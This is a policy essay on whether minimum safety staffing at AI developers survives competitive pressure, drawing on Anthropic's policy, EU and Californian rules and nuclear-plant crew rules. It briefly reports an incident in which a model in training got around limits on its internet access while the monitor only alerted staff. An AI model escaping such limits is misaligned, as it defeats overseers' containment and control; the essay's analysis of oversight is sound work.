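# Minimum safety staffing at AI developers, and whether it holds under competitive pressure

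## What a staffing minimum is and the ways it can fail

A staffing minimum is a rule that forbids an organisation from running a safety function with less than a stated number, ratio or share of qualified people. A safety function is work meant to prevent, detect or stop harm. At an AI developer, this includes testing models before release, monitoring them while they run, protecting them from theft and halting them when something goes wrong. Regulators already set staffing minimums for nuclear plants, merchant ships and some hospitals. AI developers are a harder case because a handful of them are competing to build the most capable models, and a company that puts staff and time into safety may face rivals that don't.

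A decision by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an idea of what a developer may give up to staff safety work. In November 2026 the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Leading US developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a good part of a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and writes that the company has many times given up revenue or chunks of its lead. He has an interest in presenting the company this way, but the delay itself is on record.

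Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, wants developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy so that one human error does not cause a disaster. Backup staff are expensive and, on most days, unnecessary, so they are an obvious thing to cut. A staffing minimum is meant to prevent those cuts.

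### The kinds of rule

Rules about safety staff differ mainly in what an inspector has to count. A fixed number requires, for example, two qualified people at a post regardless of what is happening there. A ratio ties the number of staff to something countable, such as patients on a ward or AI agents running at once. A share reserves a fraction of the workforce or budget for safety. Legislators who do not want to name a figure have two weaker options. An adequacy duty requires "appropriate" or "adequate" staff, and a disclosure rule requires a company to publish its staffing but lets the company choose the level.

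None of these is best in every case. A fixed number is easy to check but doesn't adjust to workload. A ratio does, provided someone can find the right unit for measuring the work. In *Staffing Analysis Workbook for Jails*, a manual for US jail managers, Liebert and Miller (2001) decline to recommend staff-to-inmate ratios because, in their experience, no single ratio fits all jails, even those of the same size. The staff a jail needs also depends on its sightlines, the number of control posts and the kind of inmates it holds. AI developers probably differ from one another at least as much as jails do.

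A share has a different weakness, because the number of safety staff it requires can change for reasons unrelated to danger. If 10% of employees must work on safety, a company of 1,000 that hires 1,000 salespeople must double its safety staff from 100 to 200, even though its models haven't changed. If it then moves those sales jobs to a contractor, the requirement falls back to 100. An adequacy duty avoids this problem but leads to arguments after the event about what would have been adequate. Disclosure works only if customers, investors or recruits care enough to act on the figure.

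### Positions, people and staff on duty

Any staffing minimum has to specify whether it counts budgeted positions, people employed or staff on duty, because these numbers can differ. A developer might budget for eight monitoring positions, employ six people and have nobody on duty at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Liebert and Miller also distinguish between jails that are short-staffed because the budget authorises too few positions and those that cannot recruit or keep enough people to fill the positions they have.

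For work that cannot stop overnight, the natural unit is the post, a position that somebody must fill for stated hours, whoever it is. The number of people a post needs is the hours it must be filled divided by the hours one person really works. A week has 168 hours. Someone with a 40-hour contract who is available about 80% of the time, after holidays, sickness and training, supplies 32 of them:

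168 ÷ (40 × 0.8) = 5.25 people.

The jail figures are close to this. Liebert and Miller start from 2,086 contracted hours a year. In their sample form, employees in five job classifications lose between 304 and 379 of those hours, which leaves 1,707 to 1,782, or 82% to 85%. A post filled around the clock all year takes 8,760 hours, so it needs between 4.9 and 5.1 people. Emergency call centres need the same calculation, and APCO International's *Determine Net Available Work Hours (NAWH)* gives them a worksheet for it. Errors tend to make the team look bigger than it is, because managers forget long-term sick leave, light duties after an injury or the months it takes to fill a vacancy.

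A team of four is therefore too small to cover the post around the clock, even before any cuts. Four people supply 128 hours a week, which leaves 40 uncovered. To close the gap, each would have to average 42 hours a week at the post over the whole year, or about 52 hours in the weeks they work. Even then, only one person would be on duty at a time, with no cover for meal breaks. Keeping two people on duty at all times requires a team of ten or eleven.

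An incident at OpenAI suggests that an AI developer can need staff on duty at night. According to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes on Robinson's resignation, he described a model in training that got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have shut the model off automatically, but it only alerted employees. When the automatic stop fails, the remaining safeguard is an employee who reads the alert soon enough to act.

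### Five ways a minimum fails

The most visible failure is repeal. A legislature withdraws the rule, or a regulator grants a waiver that lets a firm operate below the minimum, usually for a limited time. Pressure for either is greatest when many firms cannot comply, because the regulator must then stop their work or excuse them. A company that has set its own minimum can repeal it by changing its policy.

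Firms can also break the rule and keep records that hide the violation. For example, a roster might list two people for the night shift when one of them was in another building or at home. How long this lasts depends largely on who makes the record and whether anyone can compare it with a record made for another purpose.

Substitution occurs when a firm meets the required number but weakens the protection, either by using cheaper or less qualified people or by taking staff from work the rule does not count. If a minimum covers only monitoring, a developer can move its pre-release testers to the monitoring desk and pass inspection while testing less. A firm can also substitute machines for people. Liebert and Miller allow electronic surveillance in a jail to supplement staff but not to replace them, because supervisors must be able to act as well as watch. They had cameras and motion detectors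 in mind. At an AI developer the likely substitute is another model, which can read far more transcripts than five people could, so a flat ban on counting software might make monitoring worse. But if the rule doesn't specify whether software counts, the firm can decide in its own favour.

Redefinition changes how staff are classified without changing who works there or what they do. An engineer who spends Friday afternoons on safety tests is counted as a member of the safety staff. The boundary between safety work and product work is blurry at AI companies, since training a model to follow instructions reliably is both. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in jails. Liebert and Miller advise against assigning supervisors to a specific post, since they must be free to move around the building and respond to problems. Counting a supervisor toward a post fills the roster without adding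 anyone.

Finally, a minimum can become inadequate without anyone breaking, waiving or redefining it, because the work grows while the required number of staff stays the same. A jail needs more staff when it is crowded, admits more people or holds more dangerous inmates, but a fixed minimum doesn't adjust for any of these. As an invented example, suppose a rule requires one person to review alerts from AI agents. A thousand agents together raise ten alerts an hour, and each takes three minutes to judge, so the reviewer is busy for half of every hour. Ten thousand agents at the same rate would produce 300 minutes of work an hour, and the rule would still require only one person.

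### When a firm keeps the rule

A firm that looks only at cost keeps a staffing minimum when

*pF* + *L* > *W* + *V*.

Here *p* is the chance that somebody detects a breach, *F* is the penalty, *L* is the extra loss the firm expects from accidents if it breaks the rule, *W* is the wages it would save, and *V* is the value of the time it would gain.

Suppose, for illustration, that the post costs 5.25 salaries of $400,000, or $2.1 million a year, and that leaving it empty adds $20 million to the firm's expected accident losses. If wages are the only cost of complying, the firm will follow the rule even without inspections, because the added loss exceeds the wages. Now suppose the rule forbids a launch until the post is full, hiring takes a month, and a month's lead over a rival is worth $100 million. The right-hand side becomes $102.1 million, nearly all of it from *V*, the value of the lead.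 For the firm to comply, the penalty must then exceed $821 million if the chance of detection is one in ten, or about $164 million if it is one in two.

It also distorts *L*, since the firm counts only the harm that falls on itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI developers that each gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the danger their speed creates. The paper also examines the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord includes safety controls and audits but no penalties, so *F* is zero, apart from embarrassment.

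The chance of detection also depends on whether the outside evaluator has enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework under which CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could ship if CAISI missed its deadline, so the check would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough people to keep up. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists whistleblower protections among the provisions of Californian and EU law. These offer another route to detection, because the members of a short-handed team know that it is short-handed.

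Real firms weigh more than this. Amodei argues that competition can also pull standards up, because recruits choose employers partly for their safety practices, which rivals then copy. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds some support for this in a model of an AI supply chain. In the model, competition among the firms that build products on a language model generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider of the underlying model, which is the role large AI developers mostly play, may still invest too little because it does not capture the full value of its safety work.

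### Two firms and one rule

The condition above covers a single firm. Suppose instead that there are two, A and B, and each earns 3 if both keep the minimum. A firm that cuts staff below the minimum gains 1, after accounting for wages, time and its own accident risk, and the other firm loses 2 in customers and position. These figures are also invented. In the second and third cases, a firm bound by the rule expects a penalty of 2 if it cuts.

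| Choices | No enforced rule | Rule binds both | Rule binds A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 3 |
| A keeps, B cuts | A 1, B 4 | A 1, B 2 | A 1, B 4 |
| A cuts, B keeps | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 1 | A 2, B 1 |
| Both cut | A 2, B 2 | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 2 |
| Where self-interest leads | Both cut | Both keep | A keeps, B cuts |

Without an enforced rule, A does better by cutting whether B keeps its staff (4 against 3) or cuts too (2 against 1), and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut and get 2 each, although they would prefer the 3 each would get if neither cut. If both face a penalty for cutting, each does better by not cutting, so neither incurs the penalty. If the rule binds only A, A gets 1 and B gets 4, which gives A a strong reason to seek a waiver. Similarly, in Gan's model, when one developer slows to the pace that would suit them all, its rivals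 slow only part of the way.

The size of the dilemma depends on how much a firm minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which firms trade safety for a better chance of winning, and "enmity" measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. Enmity ranges from zero, where losing is as good as winning and no firm has a reason to cut safety, to full, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

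There may also be no dilemma between the firms. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race in which two careful companies earn 1.0 each per round and two careless ones earn 2.0 each. A company that is careless alone earns 2.4, and its careful rival earns 0.6. Carelessness therefore raises a company's own payoff by 1.4 and lowers its rival's by only 0.4, so both do better per round when both are careless. But a random draw at the end may take everything from a careless company. Leaving aside the prize for winning, the risk of that loss would have to exceed one half for both to do better by being careful. If the real industry resembles this game, developers will not welcome a rule that binds them all, and the case for one rests on harm to everybody else.

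Weak penalties do little in such a race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a company caught skipping precautions loses only its payoff for that round. To deter carelessness with that penalty and the payoffs just given, an inspector would have to catch a careless company 58% of the time if its rival is careful, and 70% of the time if its rival is careless too.

Even a rule that binds every developer has limited effect if it governs safety effort but not speed. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing developers devote 5% of their computing power to safety and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each to devote 25% lowers that chance to 53.6%, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1%. The starting figures are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and they concern computing power, so they can't be used to estimate what staff would achieve.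 The comparison is still relevant to how a staffing minimum is written, because a minimum that halts work until the post is filled also limits speed, which one that only adds people does not do.

### Telling competitive pressure from other causes

Thin safety staffing is not proof of competitive pressure, because companies also cut costs even without close rivals, and sometimes there are too few qualified people to hire.

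When a shortage of workers causes understaffing, funded positions stay empty even though the firm advertises them at rising pay, and its rivals can't fill theirs either. Ordinary cost-cutting tends to reach every department and track the firm's finances. Neither explanation fits well if a developer shrinks its safety team while hiring engineers for its next product. Competitive pressure is a better explanation when the cuts cluster around a rival's launch, when internal documents give the rival as the reason, or when staffing recovers once the rival has to meet the same rule. The strongest evidence would come from comparing firms that hire from the same pool of workers under the same rule and differ only in how much competition they face. Frontier AI has too few firms for that comparison, so much of the evidence has to come from documents, timing and insiders' testimony.

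That testimony needs careful interpretation. Globes reports that Robinson traces the problem to a Silicon Valley culture that prizes speed and self-confidence and deals with problems after they appear. A company with that culture might run short-handed even without rivals, although his description of a company springing "from one launch to the next" sounds like competition. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, instead blames relations between the companies. In EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he argues that one developer's good example may have little effect on rivals without trust and cooperation. Both men saw the work from inside, but their views may be unrepresentative because both had left, and employees who think their team is large enough seldom publish letters about it.

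## What AI developers' frameworks and AI laws say about safety staff

Former employees can describe how understaffed a safety team was, but whether the company broke a promise depends on its written commitments. Large AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. The European Union and several US states have adopted rules about those risks, and the White House accord adds voluntary commitments.

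Anthropic's framework, the EU's code of practice, California's SB 53 and the White House accord set no numerical minimum for safety staff. Some of these texts call for "sufficient" or "appropriate" resources, and the accord calls for a team without giving its size. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft write their own frameworks, which may differ on this point.

### Anthropic's policy

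Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary document about catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has several clauses about people, some of which include a number.

| Clause | Number | What an outside reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| A Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy | One | Whether somebody holds the position |
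| The officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" | None | Whether the officer does this, but not whether the resources are enough |
| Employees who receive the unredacted risk reports | At least 200 | How many received them |
| People to whom staff can report a breach of the policy | More than one, including an executive who does not report to the officer | Whether staff have the choice |
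| Outside reviewers for certain risk reports | At least one | Whether the review took place, and what it found |

The officer is the closest thing here to a staffing minimum, because Anthropic promises to keep the position. It isn't a post in the sense used earlier, since nobody has to fill it for stated hours. But the officer must approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, so in principle some work can't go ahead without the officer. A staffing minimum would extend that arrangement to the people who do testing and monitoring.

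The figure of 200 refers to readers, who can work on anything and need not be safety staff. Their role is to object if the public version of a risk report leaves out something important.

The "sufficient resources" clause is an adequacy duty, and it is hard to test because the officer who oversees the resources also makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation", which gives the officer a large say in what "sufficient" means. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, a reviewer could confirm that the officer had looked at the monitoring team's budget but would have no reason to ask whether six people were enough.

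Anthropic can also change the policy without outside consent. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

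Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can lose out internally. Its policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals meant to advance work that can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The goals are not firm commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress.

Anthropic's risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, could do more to protect safety staffing. They don't have to state how many people work on safety, but once a report describes a safeguard as in place, Anthropic must either maintain it or report noteworthy changes. If a report described a monitoring desk with two people on duty at all hours, the company would have to disclose a lasting cut to one.

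In an appendix, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a rival's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the rival has adopted a significantly better one and it could do the same at similar or lower cost. A staffing minimum could qualify. This partly answers Zarkesh's doubt about whether one developer's good example influences the others. However, Anthropic adds that it would not necessarily delay development or deployment to catch up. Delay made up nearly the whole cost in the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to comply, so the promise covers only the less expensive part of adopting a minimum.

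The policy requires more scrutiny when the company relies on its rivals' behaviour to justify a decision. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose. The policy does not require this approval for a cut in safety staff.

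### Numbers that Anthropic wrote and then loosened

The first version of the policy was more specific. It called for evaluations of a model's dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024, the company disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). The company, which can rewrite the policy itself, then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the extra days had produced better tests, and that the short interval made teams put frequency ahead of thoroughness.

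The same revision replaced a figure of 1% of compute for elicitation with a general duty to match the effort an adversary might make. Elicitation means trying to draw out everything a model can do before judging whether it is dangerous. The 1% figure was a share of computing power rather than of people, and it lasted 13 months.

Until July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance were to receive the company's fully unredacted risk reports. Now at least 200 employees must receive them. Anthropic cites the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth as reasons for the change. As the company grows, the minimum of 200 will cover a smaller share of its staff.

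These changes may all have been sensible, and Anthropic's reasons for them don't mention rivals. But Anthropic attributes the February 2026 rewrite to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A safety staffing minimum that delayed a launch would meet the same objection, so by this reasoning it would belong with the industry-wide recommendations unless rivals had one too.

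### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts safety duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies by other adequate means. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

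The Code contains the most explicit staffing duty of these rules. Signatories must assign responsibility for managing systemic risk and give those people appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. They must also keep risk management staff independent. Model evaluation teams need adequate staff and engineering support. A developer should normally also bring in "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" for a new model, but can skip them if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

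The only relevant number is the Code's recommendation that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release. One evaluator working for 20 days would satisfy this, and so would ten, though ten would supply 200 person-days of testing instead of 20. Whether one evaluator is too few depends on what "adequate" means.

Under this wording, a regulator could prove that a company's resources were not appropriate if the company had made nobody responsible for a risk or had no qualified person to run a test. In less extreme cases, the regulator would need other evidence, such as a backlog of unread alerts, tests that the company planned but never ran, or a message in which a manager refused the head of testing's request for four more people. Most of this evidence is inside the company. A bank regulator enforcing a similar duty faced the same problem in the case of TD Bank, discussed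 below.

The Code could become more demanding without any change to its text. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as one that goes beyond best practice. A regulator could argue that a framework without a staffing minimum was no longer state of the art, but only once several leading developers had adopted one.

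### How a state law can make a promise binding

California's SB 53 lets developers design their own safeguards but holds them to what they publish. Its stricter tier covers companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Each company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen quote the penalty clause, which applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

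If a framework promises, for example, that two trained people will be on duty at all times to watch the AI agents working inside the company, the company would be legally bound by that number even though the legislature didn't choose it. If the rosters then showed only one person on duty on 14 nights in a year, California would have to prove that the framework promised two people and that only one was there. It wouldn't have to show that two was the right number or that anyone was harmed, although the size of the penalty would depend on how severe the violation was.

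If the framework instead promises "sufficient" staff, the same 14 nights prove very little, because the company can reply that traffic was light and one person could cope. The state would need experts to argue otherwise, and the company knows far more about its own systems than they do.

A numeric staffing minimum would also help employees. SB 53 protects California staff from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the law, which includes violating its own published framework. An employee working alone on a shift for which the framework requires two people would have an obvious reason to believe this. If the framework required only "sufficient" staff, an employee who thought the team was overstretched would have to judge what "sufficient" means before speaking up, and might well keep quiet.

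This gives a cautious company a reason not to write down a minimum number of safety staff. A developer that promises two people and has one on duty has broken the law, while a rival that promises "appropriate oversight" and has nobody on duty may not have. A written number also binds only the company that writes it, so that company is in the same position as firm A when the rule bound A alone. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it to leave the number out, or to promise one person when it usually has three.

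A company can also choose which document to put a promise in, so it could keep its most ambitious promises out of the legally binding one. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves that law's requirements to such documents. Including the clause on "sufficient resources" in the voluntary policy therefore probably doesn't make it enforceable under SB 53.

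*Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's view that under the law a company's transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". A developer that wants fewer people on duty can still rewrite its framework, but rivals, reporters and its own staff can compare the versions. How much that deters the developer depends on whether any of them object.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but with faster incident reporting and more detailed frameworks. Requiring more detail might lead companies to describe their safety teams, and a regulator could then check those descriptions, but it does not by itself produce a staffing number. Illinois has gone further on outside checks with SB 315. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes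 that Illinois requires safety audits and that California passed laws in October 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors. An auditor can compare a company's staff roster with its promises much more easily than a reader of its website can, but only if the promises are specific enough.

### The White House accord

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and President Trump signed the one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models with internal controls, "empower an internal team" to make sure those controls work, partner with an outside auditor or evaluator, and designate a board committee to oversee the rest.

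The internal team is the closest the accord comes to a staffing requirement. The team has a safety function: it must check that monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and see that any problems are fixed. But the accord doesn't specify the team's size, qualifications or hours. It also doesn't ask that the team be independent, though it uses that word for the auditor and the board committee. A company could give the task to three engineers who built the monitoring system and who still have plenty of product work to do.

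An outsider could therefore establish little more than whether a company has a team, an auditor and a committee. Crowell & Moring observe that many developers already have internal safety teams, so some signatories may have met this part of the accord without hiring anybody. Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public promise, even though the accord has no penalties. That is a real possibility, but it would be hard for a company to break a promise that only requires a team of some kind.

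The accord may matter more for what the companies do next. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and that the signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. If they agreed on how many people should watch AI agents overnight, SB 53 could give the agreement some legal effect, because it requires each large developer to describe how it approaches incorporating "industry-consensus best practices". A company would have to address the standard in its framework and then follow whatever it had written. But an agreement among rivals also carries legal risk, and plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

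Congress could also require these safeguards directly. The signatories accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Crowell & Moring report that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, includes many of the same principles. If lawmakers copied the clause on the internal team unchanged, every developer would need such a team but could still choose its size.

### Whether the wording should be flexible

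Supporters of flexible wording have a reasonable case. As with jails, one number may not suit every case, since a minimum that works for a company with thousands of AI agents might make no sense for one with 50. Safety work is also spread across teams. Anthropic's planned monitoring of its own AI development involves keeping logs, looking for security threats, watching for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and checking training data. A rule that counted the members of a "safety team" would miss many of the people doing this work, and might encourage the company to move them onto that team just to raise the count.

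Safety testing tools also change quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) that would match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, nearly three months early, with an automated system. The comparison is the company's own and covers only safeguards against biological weapons, but it suggests that a law requiring a fixed number of human testers, say 50, could within months be making developers pay for work that a machine does as well.

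The main objection to flexible wording is that it leaves the decision with the company that saves money by cutting staff. Suppose a monitoring team shrinks from twelve people to ten, then to eight, then to six. The company can defend each cut, since ten people are nearly as good as twelve, and no cut breaches a limit that an employee or a regulator could cite. Anthropic could report that its evaluations were three days late because there was a fixed time limit. Nobody can measure how far a company falls short of "sufficient resources", which makes the shortfall easier to accept when it is competing with other developers.

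The arguments for flexibility also apply more to some safety work than to other work. Automation can change how many testers a company needs within months. It has less effect on whether somebody should be awake to act when an automatic stop fails, as one did in the OpenAI incident that Robinson described. A staffing minimum for that post could stay the same while the tools changed.

Differences between companies are a reason not to give every developer the same number, but each developer could still have its own. A law modelled on SB 53 could require every framework to state how many qualified people will be on duty for certain functions, and let each company choose the number. No developer could then gain an advantage by leaving the number out, but developers could still compete by promising fewer people. The law would therefore need either a minimum or someone with the authority to reject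 a number that was too low.

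## Nuclear power plants: a fixed number of licensed operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear reactors, sets the minimum control room crew for the large reactors running today. Under a newer rule, a company building a different kind of plant can propose its own minimum, which the NRC can reject.

A regulation called 10 CFR 50.54(m) sets the fixed number. It followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted. Until then, a plant needed only one licensed person at the controls and a senior operator who could be on call, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). The NRC published the new rule in July 1983 and gave plants until January 1984 to comply. A plant that needed longer had to apply by October and show good cause.

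### The crew table and the people behind it

An operator runs the controls, and a senior operator can also direct other operators. The table below, from the NRC's 2005 *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests*, gives the smallest crew allowed on each shift, with senior operators first and operators second. A reactor counts as running unless it is in cold shutdown or refuelling.

| Reactors running | One reactor | Two reactors, one control room | Two reactors, two control rooms | Three reactors, two control rooms | Three reactors, three control rooms |
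|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 3 |
| One | 2 + 2 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 2 + 4 |
| Two | – | 2 + 3 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 5, or 2 + 4 if the two share a control room | 3 + 5 |
| Three | – | – | – | 3 + 5 | 4 + 6 |

According to the guidance, the policy behind these figures is to have enough people to run the plant safely, "plus one more, in case something happens to one of them".

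The NRC's *Conditions of licenses* also specifies where some operators must be. While a reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. When workers load or move fuel in the core, a senior operator with no other duties must supervise them directly.

A plant with a single running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators on every shift. NRC reviewers look for enough licensed staff to fill five shift rotations, which makes 4 × 5 = 20 people, close to the 21 that the earlier calculation for a round-the-clock post gives for the same crew. With two running reactors in separate control rooms, the crew is seven and the plant needs 35 people. If the reactors share a control room, the crew is five and the plant needs 25, ten fewer. If a rule for AI developers set the number of staff per monitoring centre,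 a company could halve the requirement by merging two centres.

Plants seem to keep more operators than required. The NRC's *Operator Licensing* page lists about 3,600 active licensed operators at power reactors. The country has fewer than 100 such reactors, so the average is at least 36 per reactor. Some licence holders probably teach or manage instead of working regular shifts, but a plant with exactly 20 would be short of operators as soon as one had a long illness.

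### When somebody doesn't turn up

A plant's technical specifications, the detailed operating limits attached to its licence, allow for unexpected absences, such as someone falling ill on the way to work. Without this allowance, every plant would eventually breach its staffing rule. The NRC's *Minimum Shift Crew Composition*, for example, lets a crew run one person short for up to two hours, provided the plant acts immediately to restore the full crew. Another plant's specifications, also held by the NRC, contain the same allowance. They also require a fire brigade of at least five people, which cannot include the three members of the minimum crew needed to shut the reactor down safely during a fire.

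A plant can't plan to run a short crew for the two hours. In nostem's *Q94 — Shift Complement / Unexpected Absence*, a practice question on an unofficial study site for operators, a reactor operator at the Salem plant learns at the end of a shift that his relief isn't coming. The correct answer is that he has to stay, because the post can't go empty at shift change.

Finding a replacement can be hard even with several operators on the list. nostem's *JPM SRO-A2 — Evaluate Shift Staffing and Take Corrective Actions* has trainees choose among four operators who might fill a gap. One drank alcohol within the past five hours, another is taking medication that affects their work, and a third would exceed the limit on working hours, so only the remaining operator can come in. Because a gap of under two hours is legal, counting violations would understate how often crews run short.

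### Why the rule is hard to evade

The NRC licenses each operator individually. Under the federal regulation *Conditions of licenses*, an operator's licence can't be transferred, covers only the plant it names, and becomes inactive if the holder stops working shifts. A plant therefore can't fill a gap in the crew with an unlicensed engineer or borrow an operator from another site. A second regulation, *Notification of change in operator or senior operator status*, requires the plant to tell the NRC within 30 days when a licensed operator leaves or permanently changes job. These notices give the agency its own list of operators to compare with the plant's shift logs. NRC inspectors who work at the site full time can also enter the control room and count the operators on shift.

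The crew requirement is a condition of the plant's operating licence, which the NRC can suspend or revoke if the plant ignores it. An AI developer would face a similar risk if a regulator made safety staffing a condition of permission to train or release a model.

These controls make it hard to substitute cheaper or less qualified people, but they also make a shortage harder to fix. When several operators leave one plant, the industry has no spare operators to send, and the shortage can last as long as it takes to train replacements.

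### Asleep at Peach Bottom

Licences and logs show that the right people are in the building, but less about what they are doing there. On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that over at least five months, control room staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or neglected their duties, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.

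On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The plant would still have passed a headcount, because all four were in the room. Having one extra person gives little protection in this case, because everyone on a night shift is tired for the same reason. The plant may also have broken the rule on the number of operators. Stello (1988), then the NRC's most senior staff official, writes in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that operators had at times left the control room area unattended.

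In June 1985, according to a later NRC document, one of the inspectors saw an operator sitting at the reactor's control panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back, apparently asleep. The shutdown came 21 months later, and only after a tip. The NRC concluded that managers at every level of the plant knew or should have known about the sleeping, so the company's own supervision could not be relied on to expose it.

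The NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million. It also fined 33 operators between $500 and $1,000 each, the first time it had penalised individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, roughly 200 times the proposed fine, mostly for changes to the plant and replacement electricity. The plant was still closed when the NRC published its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* in October 1988, 18 months after the shutdown order.

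The NRC was much more lenient when security guards slept at the same plant in 2007. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, finds no apparent reason for the difference. One possible reason is that guards don't run the reactor, and the crew table doesn't cover them. Still, a company that can't predict whether the NRC will close its plant or only reprimand it has less to fear than the $250 million suggests.

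### Limits on working hours

A staffing minimum can make operators tired, because a plant with too few of them can fill every post by making them work longer hours. Older technical specifications for one plant, in the NRC's files, required adequate shift coverage "without routine heavy use of overtime".

Part 26 of the NRC's regulations now sets numerical limits on working hours. The exam task about the four operators uses two of them. Operators may work no more than 16 hours in any 24-hour period, and they must have at least 10 hours off between shifts. If the relief doesn't arrive, an operator at the end of a 12-hour shift can stay for at most four more hours. A plant therefore can't meet its staffing minimum for long by keeping the same four people on duty.

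Plants can waive the limits in some circumstances. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* sets four conditions for a waiver and involves a shift manager or senior site manager in the decision. In one of its examples, a security officer has to go home once a colleague's presence restores sufficient staffing. Making the decision on site is practical in the middle of the night, but it lets an understaffed organisation judge its own need for a waiver.

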